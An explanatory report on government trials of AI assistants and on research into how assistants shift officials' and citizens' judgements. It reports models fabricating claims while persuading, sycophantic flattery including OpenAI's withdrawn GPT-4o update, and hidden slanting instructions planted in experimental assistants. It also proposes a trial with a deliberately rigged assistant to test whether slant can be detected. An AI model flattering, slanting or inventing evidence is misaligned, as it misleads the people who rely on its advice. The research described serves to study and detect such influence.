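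The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 Copilot users with 2,535 non-users of similar grade and business area. Both groups estimated how long they spent on eight routine tasks, and the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, job and interest in AI. They had fixed the analysis plan before collecting data, so they could not choose the most favourable result afterwards.

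The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024) covers an earlier trial in Australia, for which staff in 56 agencies nominated themselves. Only 831 people answered the final survey, about one for every seven licences. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) covers a separate, smaller group. The Treasury surveyed participants and their managers but did not measure time saved.

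Volunteers in Pennsylvania's ChatGPT pilot reported in exit surveys that they saved 95 minutes a day, according to Government Technology, a news site. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) warns that the volunteers were not representative of the state's workforce.

| Pilot | Dates | Users | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
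| Government Digital Service, UK | Sept–Dec 2024 | 20,000; selection varied by department | None | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Business and Trade, UK | Oct–Dec 2024 | 1,000; about 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random | Five non-users in observed tasks, six in interviews | Up to 1.3 hours saved per task |
| Department for Work and Pensions, UK | Oct 2024–March 2025 | 3,549 volunteers and nominees | 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes saved a day |
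| Digital Transformation Agency, Australia | Jan–June 2024 | About 5,765 volunteers | None | 69% said they worked faster |
| Australian Treasury | May–Aug 2024 | 218 volunteers | None | 49% said they worked faster |
| Commonwealth of Pennsylvania | One year; report in March 2025 | 175 volunteers | None | 95 minutes saved a day |

All six pilots used models from 2024 or early 2025. Current models are much better, so the results on speed and accuracy are mostly out of date, but people still quote the headline numbers. The Philadelphia Inquirer repeated Pennsylvania's figure of 95 minutes in August 2026, in an article that also reported Massachusetts's plan to give ChatGPT to 40,000 state employees. Microsoft has promoted Copilot with the British figure of 26 minutes, without mentioning that users estimated it themselves.

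### Why the headline savings differ

The Government Digital Service counted every answer above an hour as 60 minutes, so its average could not have reached Pennsylvania's 95 minutes, however much time users saved. Pennsylvania's result also comes from a small group of volunteers. North Carolina staff used ChatGPT, as Pennsylvania's did, and reported saving 30 to more than 60 minutes a day (NC Department of State Treasurer, *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT*, 2025).

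The Department for Work and Pensions' 19 minutes, which looks like the most cautious figure, is probably an average per task rather than a total for the day. The department's estimates for the eight tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching, and average 19. By these estimates, someone who did all eight every day would save 155 minutes, yet only 30% of users said they saved more than an hour. Either most users do only a few of these tasks on a given day, or the estimates are too high.

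The same figure depends heavily on the adjustment for users' interest in AI. The estimated saving was 10 to 12 minutes before the adjustment and 19 minutes after it. The researchers suggest that keen people spend longer on these tasks with or without Copilot, so a simple comparison hides part of the saving. This may be right, but an adjustment that nearly doubles the result needs better data. The researchers asked users about their initial interest months after the trial began, and acknowledge that using Copilot may have influenced the answers.

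Assigning licences at random would avoid this problem. The Department for Business and Trade assigned about 300 of its 1,000 licences at random, but it did not compare those users' time savings with the time that staff without licences took. It found no significant difference in satisfaction between assigned users and volunteers. However, only about 54 assigned users (18%) returned a usable diary, compared with about 246 of the roughly 700 volunteers (35%), so the assigned users who returned one may have been nearly as keen as the volunteers.

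The department did better at separating gross savings from net ones. It asked users whether they had used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task without Copilot. If they had discarded the output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time as a loss. Counting these losses lowers the average saving from about 63 minutes per task to about 27, when 15 kinds of task are weighted by how often they appear in the diaries. Discarded output accounts for about 10 minutes of that fall, and tasks that users would not have done without Copilot account for the rest.

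Counting every new task as a loss is harsh, because a summary of a report that nobody would otherwise have read may be worth having even though it saves no time. Many pilots would probably report smaller savings if their evaluators asked these two questions.

Checking also takes time. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Key insights*, up to 7% of respondents, depending on the task, said Copilot made the work slower, partly because they had to verify what it wrote. Some read the whole output looking for errors.

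Managers disagreed about the benefits. About 65% of managers in the wider Australian survey saw improvements in their teams' efficiency and quality, but they were trial participants themselves. When the Treasury surveyed its participants' managers, 80% saw no effect on the timeliness of their teams' work. Minutes saved on emails may be too scattered for a manager to notice, or staff may overestimate them. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, although it had collected little data on this. Some staff said they used the time for a lunchtime walk, which benefited them but isn't the kind of benefit governments promote.

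### What 26 minutes a day is worth

The Government Digital Service converts its 26 minutes a day into 13 working days a year. This is correct for a year of 225 working days of 450 minutes each:

26 × 225 ÷ 450 = 13

On these assumptions, each minute saved daily is worth half a working day a year.

The 26 minutes describes only the 36% of users who answered the survey. They were probably keener than the rest: only 2% of them had never used Copilot, whereas usage data shows that about 20% of licence holders were inactive over a typical 30 days. Suppose the people who did not answer saved half as much, or 13 minutes. The average for all users is then:

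0.356 × 26 + 0.644 × 13 ≈ 17.6 minutes, or 8.8 days a year

If users also discard some output, and this removes a sixth of the saving, roughly as it did in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, the saving falls to 14.7 minutes, or 7.3 days. If whoever receives each user's work also spends five extra minutes a day correcting it, the saving falls to 9.7 minutes, or just under five days.

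If new tasks also count as losses, as in that department's full adjustment, the time saved falls to 2.6 minutes a day, or 1.3 days a year. These figures are illustrations, and the true saving could be higher. For example, users may improve with practice, and the people who didn't answer the survey may have been too busy.

Even the smaller figures could justify buying the software. The Australian Treasury calculated that a mid-level official needs to move only about 13 minutes a week from low-value to high-value work to cover the cost of a licence. If British costs are similar, a saving of 2.6 minutes a day just reaches that threshold, and 9.7 minutes a day is more than three times it. But a good financial case doesn't show that an assistant's advice is sound, because an assistant that favoured its supplier's interests could save just as many minutes.

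### Summaries, slides and spreadsheets

The Department for Business and Trade's results vary greatly by task. The diary figures below are average minutes saved per task, and the observed times are in minutes and seconds.

| Task | Saving in diaries | Saving after adjustments | Observed time with / without Copilot | Accuracy out of 5 with / without Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research or reports | 96 | 48 | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4.0 / 2.5 |
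| Drafting documents | 90 | 78 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Analysing data | 120 | 36 | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Making slides | 48 | 0 | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5.0 |
| Writing emails | 12 | 12 | 7:30 / 7:43 | 4.3 / 4.0 |

Copilot did best at summarising, the observed task closest to a private office's work. People who used it to compare two reports took less than a third as long as those without it and scored higher for accuracy. But the department advises caution, and each average comes from two or three people, so one slow reader in the group without Copilot could account for much of the gap.

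Self-reports were least reliable for data analysis. Participants who kept diaries thought Copilot saved them time on this task, but the people the evaluators observed were slower and less accurate with Copilot than without it. When making slides, Copilot users saved almost eight minutes but made many more mistakes. The slides were for senior staff, who would normally see only the finished product.

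Results from the other pilots were broadly similar for summarising and drafting. Australian users estimated that they saved about an hour a day on each, and about 35 minutes on data analysis or slides. The Digital Transformation Agency warned that its figures were probably an upper bound, because they assume that people do these tasks every day. In the British cross-government survey, respondents reported saving the most time on drafting documents, at 24 minutes, compared with 19 on presentations and 9 on scheduling meetings.

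Results for routine office tasks are less consistent. The Department for Work and Pensions estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day on scheduling, while the Department for Business and Trade's diaries show a loss of 36 minutes per scheduling task after adjustments. The second figure is weak because it is based on only 14 diary entries.

Copilot was less useful for policy work. Policy teams told the Government Digital Service that it handled nuance and sources with contrasting opinions poorly. At the Department for Business and Trade, people in legal and policy roles found it useful for simple tasks but not particularly useful for their main work. Writing a submission to a minister largely means weighing contrasting opinions, so an average across all civil servants probably overstates how much Copilot helped the people who write submissions.

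### Senior staff

Senior officials liked Copilot but reported saving somewhat less time with it than lower-ranking staff. In Australia, 93% of senior executives were positive about it, one of the highest shares of any group. They estimated that it saved them 0.86 hours a day on summarising and 0.78 hours on first drafts, compared with 1.06 and 1.10 hours for junior and mid-level staff. Junior staff usually write first drafts and take notes, so they have more of this work to save time on.

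In the British survey, middle-grade civil servants reported saving the most time, more than 29 minutes a day. The most senior civil servants said Copilot helped them most with working together in Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat software. On average, about 45% of them agreed with each statement about benefits, compared with about 55% of the middle grades.

Few senior people contributed to any of these figures. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Methodological limitations*, senior executives made up 5.3% of respondents to the final survey (about 44 people) but only 1.9% of the workforce. The Australian Treasury gave licences to six senior executives outside the main trial group and left their experience out of its evaluation.

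Assistants may influence senior officials as much as other staff despite the lower savings, because senior officials also read what junior colleagues write with an assistant. In the Australian trial, 61% of managers could not confidently identify Copilot's output.

### Errors, slant and decisions

The evaluators paid more attention to errors than to any other way an assistant might mislead an official. At the Department for Business and Trade, 22% of diarists recalled Copilot presenting something false or misleading as fact, and 43% did not. The rest were unsure, had not used it or did not answer. The 22% is probably too low, because a user who believes a false statement will answer "no". At the Department for Work and Pensions, 85% of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting summaries as good or very good. People can judge this reasonably well if they attended the meeting, but not if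 they used the summary because they missed it.

Across these six evaluations, only in the 11 observed sessions did markers assess work done with and without an assistant against a common standard, and they did not separately count what summaries left out. Users at the Department for Work and Pensions mentioned wrong emphasis and overgeneralised summaries, which they considered manageable, but they could correct only the omissions and distortions they noticed.

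None of the evaluators tested for political or commercial slant. Australian participants worried that Copilot leaned towards western norms and misused First Nations images and words. One said, "It's difficult to account for a bias that you are yet to identify." Pennsylvania's volunteers sometimes had to correct ChatGPT's answers for bias, according to Government Technology. These warnings are useful, but a user who sees one answer at a time may not recognise a consistent preference, such as one for voluntary codes over regulation.

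The evidence on reliance is indirect. In the cross-government survey, 63% of users believed they would be less productive without Copilot, which shows that they valued it but not that they trusted it too much. The Department for Business and Trade's diaries are more revealing because they show that users spent less time checking 51% of the emails and 48% of the meeting summaries than they would have without Copilot. The text may have had fewer mistakes, or users may have trusted it too readily. The department could have distinguished the two by planting known errors and checking whether users caught them.

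Some users said they checked the output less carefully when they did not plan to share it. But an official may still base a recommendation on an unchecked summary that no one else reads.

None of the six evaluations measured whether the assistants affected decisions, although participants used them for work that informs decisions. One Australian Treasury official asked Copilot to assess three suppliers' quotes against the evaluation criteria and list the pros and cons of each. This took less than an hour, including cross-checking, instead of the usual six or seven. Another official gave Copilot the background to a policy question, asked for its opinion and was pleased with the answer.

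The Treasury recorded the first case as a time saving. It would also be useful to know whether the official would have ranked the suppliers the same way after reading all three quotes unaided. If Copilot favoured longer or better-written quotes, for example, the department could choose a worse supplier and still record a six-hour saving.

### How a trial could detect influence

A trial of an assistant's influence would have to compare what officials decide with what they would have decided without it. A government could start with fictional files, such as a proposed drinks tax with a fixed set of evidence. Policy staff would first record whether they leaned for or against the tax. The organisers would randomly assign them to write a submission with no assistant, with the ordinary assistant, or with one that had a hidden instruction to favour the tax. Senior officials would read the submissions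 without knowing how each was written, and approve or reject the tax.

The rigged assistant is there to test the trial itself. If the organisers cannot detect a slant they planted, their failure to find one in the ordinary assistant means little. They should also plant a few errors and important caveats in the files, then count how many errors the staff catch and how many caveats reach the senior officials.

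Such a trial needs many decisions. Suppose half the senior officials would approve the tax without any AI involvement, and the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. The standard approximation for the number of decisions in each group is:

7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 384

Detecting a rise to only 55% would take about 1,560 decisions per group. A single ministry has too few senior officials for this, so each would have to judge several files, and several ministries might need to take part. Decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other, which raises the number of decisions needed.

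The organisers should look at more than the average. Suppose that, unaided, 70% of officials who initially lean towards the tax would approve it, as would 30% of those who lean against it. An assistant that encourages everyone's existing view might change these figures to 80% and 20%. If the two groups are the same size, overall approval stays at 50%, and the trial would appear to show no influence even though the assistant had pushed officials further apart. The organisers therefore have to record each official's leaning beforehand, including the senior officials' if they also use an assistant.

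Adding a second company's assistant to the trial would help to show whether a slant belongs to one product or to both.

People who know they are in a test may read more carefully than they would at work, so tests with fictional files could understate the influence. Planting a slant in a real minister's papers would be unacceptable, but a government could safely study real submissions by randomising the order in which teams receive an ordinary assistant. For a few months, it could compare the options put forward by teams with and without the assistant, and which of those options ministers chose. It should give the assistant to whole teams rather than individuals, because colleagues share drafts.

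The Australian Treasury recommended phased rollouts and, once the technology matures, experimental tests. A government that already plans to phase in an assistant could randomly assign the order in which teams receive it, at almost no extra cost. It would have to do this before every team has the assistant, because after that there would be no comparison group.

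## How an assistant's answers change a user's judgement

None of the government pilots tested whether an assistant changes what officials decide, but researchers have run related experiments, mostly on members of the public. These experiments cover three effects that an assistant could have on an aide working on the drinks tax. The aide might ask whether the tax is a good idea and be persuaded by the long case the assistant makes for it. If the assistant suggests how to continue each sentence of the paper, the aide's own view may move towards the suggestions. Or the aide might ask which of two tax rates is better and accept the answer without checking it.

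A mistake is easier to catch when an argument changed the aide's mind, because the aide can repeat the argument to a sceptical colleague, who may find the flaw in it. An aide whose view shifted gradually may not know that it changed, and one who accepted a recommendation may have no argument to repeat.

### Persuasion by argument

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after exchanging messages with a model for nine minutes on average. Those who talked to the best-known models moved about 9 to 12 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect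 remained.

Lin and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on elections, which Vargiu and Nai summarise in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Nature, 2025). Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters*, the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters by 2.3 points and the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9, roughly four times the measured effect of traditional advertising. About a third of the effect lasted a month.

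The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points and about one respondent in ten changed their voting intention, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The largest shift was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Most of them had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump. In that respect, a minister's decision on a drinks tax is more like the ballot measure than the presidential election.

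A shift in someone's rating of a proposal changes their decision only if it crosses the line between no and yes. Suppose ministers' support for many proposals is spread evenly from 0 to 100, they approve everything they rate above 50, and an assistant adds 10 points to every rating. The assistant then reverses the decision on proposals that started between 40 and 50, which are a tenth of the total. If most ratings start close to 0 or 100 because the party already has a position, it reverses far fewer decisions.

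Rating something in a survey also has no consequences for the participant, unlike most decisions, so *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* included a test with real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, a conversation with Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. A conversation with a model can evidently change what people do, at least when the act is small and the cause is popular.

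Many officials will read an assistant's text in a briefing paper and never talk to the assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues tested something close to this by giving some participants a 200-word persuasive message instead of a conversation. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, which implies that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points. A minister who reads a page that an aide took from an assistant is therefore probably less exposed to persuasion than one who debates with it, but the difference is modest.

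### Why more facts persuade, including false ones

Personalisation and model size affected persuasion less than many people had feared. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point, and training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Post-training could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are the same size.

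The most effective of eight instructions on how to persuade was to present a lot of facts and evidence. The others included telling stories and appealing to the participant's moral values. Across all experimental conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

The models made more mistakes when they tried to supply more facts. About 81% of all their claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the share was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% when it was given a different instruction. David Rand, a senior researcher on both this study and the election study, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model that runs out of accurate evidence starts "grasping at straws and making up claims".

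The false claims seem to result from how much information the models give, and don't seem to be what makes them persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A supplier could therefore in principle build an assistant that is both very persuasive and very accurate. In the 2026 experiments, which used newer models, some models were already more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

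In those experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up. An official who relies on a feeling that something is wrong will therefore miss most errors. Checking each claim against a source would catch these errors but not a one-sided selection of facts. Arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as Rand put it in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

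The models' advantage over people also came largely from how much they wrote. In the 2026 experiments, an AI reply averaged 294 words and took under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Its effect fell by about four points, and it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it.

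This suggests that the one-page limit ministers impose to save time has an unexpected benefit, because it also limits the number of claims. The experiment both shortened the AI's replies and slowed the AI down, so it doesn't show how much a page limit alone would help.

### Drift while writing

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, studied a form of influence that is harder to notice than open persuasion. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw a continuation suggested by GPT-3 whenever they paused. GPT-3 had a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

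*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with a slanted assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion. Jakesch and colleagues call this "latent persuasion" because nobody composes a message for a particular audience. The model makes some views easier to write down than others, and may do so by accident.

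A later study by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues covered more than 2,500 people and more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. Even participants who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards it. About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

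The finding about people who accepted nothing implies that an office could miss some of AI's influence if it logged only the sentences that staff took from an assistant. A civil servant who rejected every suggestion would have no entries in the log, but the suggestions may still have changed the recommendation at the end of the paper.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that people who write with an AI tool stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging and developing the ideas on the screen. A civil servant who would have begun a paper on the drinks tax by remembering why the last such tax failed might instead begin by deciding whether a suggested sentence about childhood obesity is good. Even if the sentence is good, the civil servant may never consider the failed tax.

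Warning people did not stop their attitudes from shifting. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. A disclaimer like the one under ChatGPT's text box also made little difference. As a precaution, Naaman writes down his thoughts before he asks an AI for help. Offices could do the same by requiring policy officials to note a provisional view and their main reasons for it before opening the assistant.

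Suspicion seems to protect users better against open argument than against suggested text. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of common misconceptions about economics when they perceived it as politically biased. This may be because a wary reader can recognise an argument and resist it, whereas a suggestion completes a sentence the reader is already writing.

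The writing experiments probably overstate how much an ordinary assistant influences a writer's views, because the researchers set out to produce a strong slant. In early tests of Jakesch and colleagues' tool, the model began to follow participants who argued firmly for the other side, so the team added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Without such measures, an assistant and a writer may move towards each other's views to a similar degree.

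### Splitting a city's budget

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to governing. The researchers asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor and divide the remaining funds among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Each participant proposed a split, submitted it to a language model for feedback, discussed it, and then made a final decision. The researchers gave some participants a model with a liberal slant, some a conservative one and some a neutral one, without telling them.

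The table gives the average change between the first and final budget splits, in percentage points, for participants whose model leaned against their own party.

| Service | Democrats with conservative model | Republicans with liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Participants in both groups moved about 8.4% of the budget from the services their own party tends to favour to the other two, after a conversation in which they typically sent about five messages.

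The individual figures are less certain than the overall pattern. They measure change during the task, and participants who used the neutral model may also have changed their minds. Democrats who used the conservative model clearly differed from the neutral-model group on education and veterans, and Republicans who used the liberal model clearly differed from it on education and public safety. The other four changes in the table could be due to chance.

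Nearly half the participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget, much as the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, asks chatbots for a second opinion. The conservative model's answers emphasised citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal model's emphasised a fairer society and vulnerable residents, but neither model used noticeably different persuasion techniques from the neutral one. A good adviser might mention any of these themes, so a user would not detect the slant from a single conversation.

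About 54% of participants who used a slanted model recognised that it was biased, which is not much better than guessing. The model influenced those who noticed about as much as those who didn't, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from noticing. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were somewhat less affected in a few comparisons. Fisher and colleagues recommend AI education on this basis, but the evidence is weak because people who know about AI differ from others in many ways.

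In a separate task about obscure subjects, even the neutral model moved members of both parties in a liberal direction on two topics, apartment housing and a 1900 law against wildlife trafficking. The model might have had a hidden slant, or people might simply have learned what the law does and liked it.

The study's participants had nothing at stake. They also had no finance department, previous year's budget or council vote, any of which could reverse a change in a real mayor's figures. The assistant they used was GPT-3.5, now a very old model, with instructions to take a strong partisan line. The study measured only the immediate effect. That would be a serious gap in a study of voters' opinions, but it matters less for a budget, because the money stays where the mayor put it even if the mayor later has doubts.

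### Accepting an answer without an argument

An algorithm's answer can sometimes change a person's judgement without any supporting argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether 12 faces were more sad or more happy overall, then saw an algorithm's answer and could change their own. They switched in about 33% of trials when the algorithm disagreed with them and in 0.3% when it agreed. The algorithm was biased, and people who worked with it became more biased.

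Naaman's precaution would not have fully protected participants, because they answered before they saw the algorithm's judgement and still changed their answer a third of the time. Answering first did leave a record, so anyone could see when they had changed their answer and ask why.

Switching to the assistant's answer can be the right decision. If an assistant is right 80% of the time when it disagrees with an official, the official should usually accept its answer. Reliance should be calibrated, meaning that people rely on a system more when it is more likely to be right. Relying on it too much is called automation bias, and rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine is called algorithm aversion.

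*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the two errors in the general public and at the US Military Academy, which trains army officers. The military group was better calibrated and less prone to automation bias. The researchers attribute this to training in decision-making and AI, and describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Their explanation is plausible, but the academy also selects its students, who might have done better even without the training.

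The study also found that reducing one error does not automatically reduce the other. A course that only warns officials about invented quotations might therefore make them more careful with bad answers, less willing to use good ones, or both. A better course would give them both right and wrong answers, then tell them how often they had trusted each kind.

Training does not always prevent the error, as the false report on the Chinese ship showed. *What is Human in Judgment?* also points out that some of the risk comes from senior commanders' decisions, not from an individual operator's automation bias. The pressure on analysts to report faster is an example.

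### Whether officials are easier or harder to move

None of the persuasion, writing or budget experiments tested ministers, legislators or senior civil servants. The most similar group tested was future army officers, who will be in their forties or fifties before they brief a president. Any comparison between officials and the public therefore depends on working out which differences between them matter.

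Knowledge gives people some protection against being persuaded by AI, though less than officials might hope. In the election experiments, people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, AI was more persuasive than humans even among participants who knew more about the issue, by 5.4 points, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew less. Because these figures measure AI's lead over human persuaders rather than its total effect, they don't show exactly how much knowledge protects people.

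Unlike the participants, officials also hear opposing arguments. Most of the effect wears off outside the laboratory, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months in the 2026 experiments. But a minister may sign a submission within hours of reading it, so the relevant figure for that decision is 12.9 points. An objection from the Treasury helps only if it arrives before the minister signs.

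Other differences make officials more vulnerable. Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), whereas an official who opens a tool that the department supplied expects help and has less reason to be on guard. Nobody has measured how using the same assistant every day for two years on many subjects affects someone, though many civil servants will soon have done so.

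Senior officials are probably harder to persuade than the public on subjects they know well or on which their party has a position. On unfamiliar subjects, they may be about as easy to persuade as anyone else. Unfamiliar subjects are common in government because ministers can move between unrelated departments, such as from defence to fisheries.

Fisher and colleagues' budget task needs only one person and a computer, so researchers could easily repeat it with city councillors, who divide real budgets every year. If councillors' allocations moved by 2% of the budget where the public's moved by 8%, that would be good evidence that experience protects them. Researchers could also give half the councillors a colleague to argue with before the final decision, since other people may protect officials better than their own expertise does.

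### Telling good influence from bad

A minister uses an assistant well if it finds a study that everyone else had missed and the minister drops a bad plan as a result. A test that counted every change of mind as harm would class this, and most good advice, as harmful. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to separate acceptable from harmful influence that doesn't require prior agreement on which policies are right.

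Their standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Most people would accept that this process changes opinions for decent reasons. If an assistant moves people in roughly the same direction, that is some evidence that its influence is acceptable. If it moves them in a different direction, someone should investigate the cause.

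Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered, and the rest talked about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone, which makes this experiment more like ordinary use than those in which models are told to persuade. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, and the average shift on each proposal tended to match the shift in the earlier polls. The travel group's shifts showed no such match. The six models had very similar effects.

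This is reassuring about the models' general tendency, but it would not rule out a slant on a few subjects. A model could match the polls on 60 of the experiment's 65 proposals and push hard the other way on the five that affect its supplier's profits, and the overall correlation might still be fairly high. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining each large divergence individually, and consider one that benefits the model's own developer especially concerning. Half of their 12 topics were about chatbots, so their study was well suited to detecting that kind of divergence.

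The standard has other limits, most of which they acknowledge. Someone has to choose the experts and write the briefing materials for a deliberative poll, and no choice is completely neutral. Polls go out of date. An assistant might know something that the poll's participants did not, in which case moving people the other way would be an improvement.

The main difficulty for a government is that no deliberative poll exists on most questions ministers decide. A department could make a rough substitute by adapting Alexander George's idea that every serious option should have an advocate. One group of officials would hear the best supporters and opponents of the drinks tax argue their cases, while a second group discussed the tax with the assistant. If the first group became more doubtful and the second more enthusiastic, the department would have reason to examine closely what the assistant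 had told the second group.

The assistants differed from the deliberative polls in not bringing Democrats and Republicans closer together. The polls had narrowed the gap between the two parties' average opinions by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale. Hewitt and colleagues suggest the difference might arise because a chatbot tells people what they want to hear more often than a stranger from the other party does, though they did not test that explanation.

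## Assistants that agree with the person asking

AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model tends to agree with or flatter the person asking. Sycophancy is a particular problem for ministers, because many people around them already have reasons to agree, and ministers need advisers partly to hear objections.

### How models learn to agree

The ratings that developers use in post-training often come from people choosing between two answers. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, even if nobody at the company wants it to.

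People seem to prefer answers that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal conflicts, with 1,604 participants. Participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality than answers that did not simply take the user's side. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

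Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. In theory, a common form of this training multiplies the odds that the model agrees by:

(0.55 ÷ 0.45)^(1/β)

Here β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that used to agree half the time would agree about 88% of the time. Real training also rewards other things, such as accuracy, which can offset this increase.

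Sharma and colleagues documented the problem in 2023. According to *AfriSyCo* (2026), they found that assistants trained on people's preferences can shift their answers towards a user's stated belief, even when this makes the answers less accurate.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. An office that used ChatGPT that week may have received more flattering advice than the week before, without changing anything itself.

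### How the wording of a question steers the answer

A model can agree only with a view it can detect, so the user's phrasing matters. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reviews research finding that a user's opinion can override a model's learned knowledge, whether or not the user claims expertise. Models defer more to "I think the answer is X" than to the same claim attributed to someone else. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a finding that sycophancy increases when the user makes a statement instead of asking a question, and increases further when the user expresses a conviction.

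A minister who asks "Does a drinks tax reduce obesity?" will probably get a more balanced answer than one who writes "I'm convinced that a drinks tax reduces obesity. Am I right?" Politicians may tend to ask the second kind of question because they are used to speaking with conviction.

An assistant can also agree without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes sycophancy as a bias in which data people see. If a minister asks for cities where a drinks tax worked, the assistant may correctly list five and omit the ten where it failed.

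### "I asked Gemini"

The best-known political dispute over framing took place in South Korea in October 2026. The country had just abolished its prosecutors' office and split its work between a Prosecution Service and a Serious Crimes Investigation Agency. On 20 October the investigation agency's first chief, Kim Ji-yong, attended a Cabinet meeting chaired by President Lee Jae Myung.

Earlier governments had generally kept such officials away. In the 25 years from 2000, the prosecutor general never attended and the police chief attended only three times, according to a Chosun Ilbo report cited in 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026). The opposition objected that the new agency might have to investigate the president or his party.

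The next day Lee posted an answer from Google's Gemini on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026), the answer was that excluding the chiefs would contradict the Government Organization Act, which places their agencies under the president's authority, and that the objection was sophistry.

Na Kyung-won, a lawmaker in the opposition People Power Party, then published a contrary answer from Gemini. According to that answer, using the president's supervisory authority to justify the chiefs' attendance could threaten their agencies' political neutrality. She accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

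Her colleague Kim Jae-won played a recording of his own conversation with Gemini at a party meeting. According to *Один чат-бот, два ответа* (2026), published by the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, Gemini told him that attendance might be formally lawful but could still undermine public trust in the agencies' independence.

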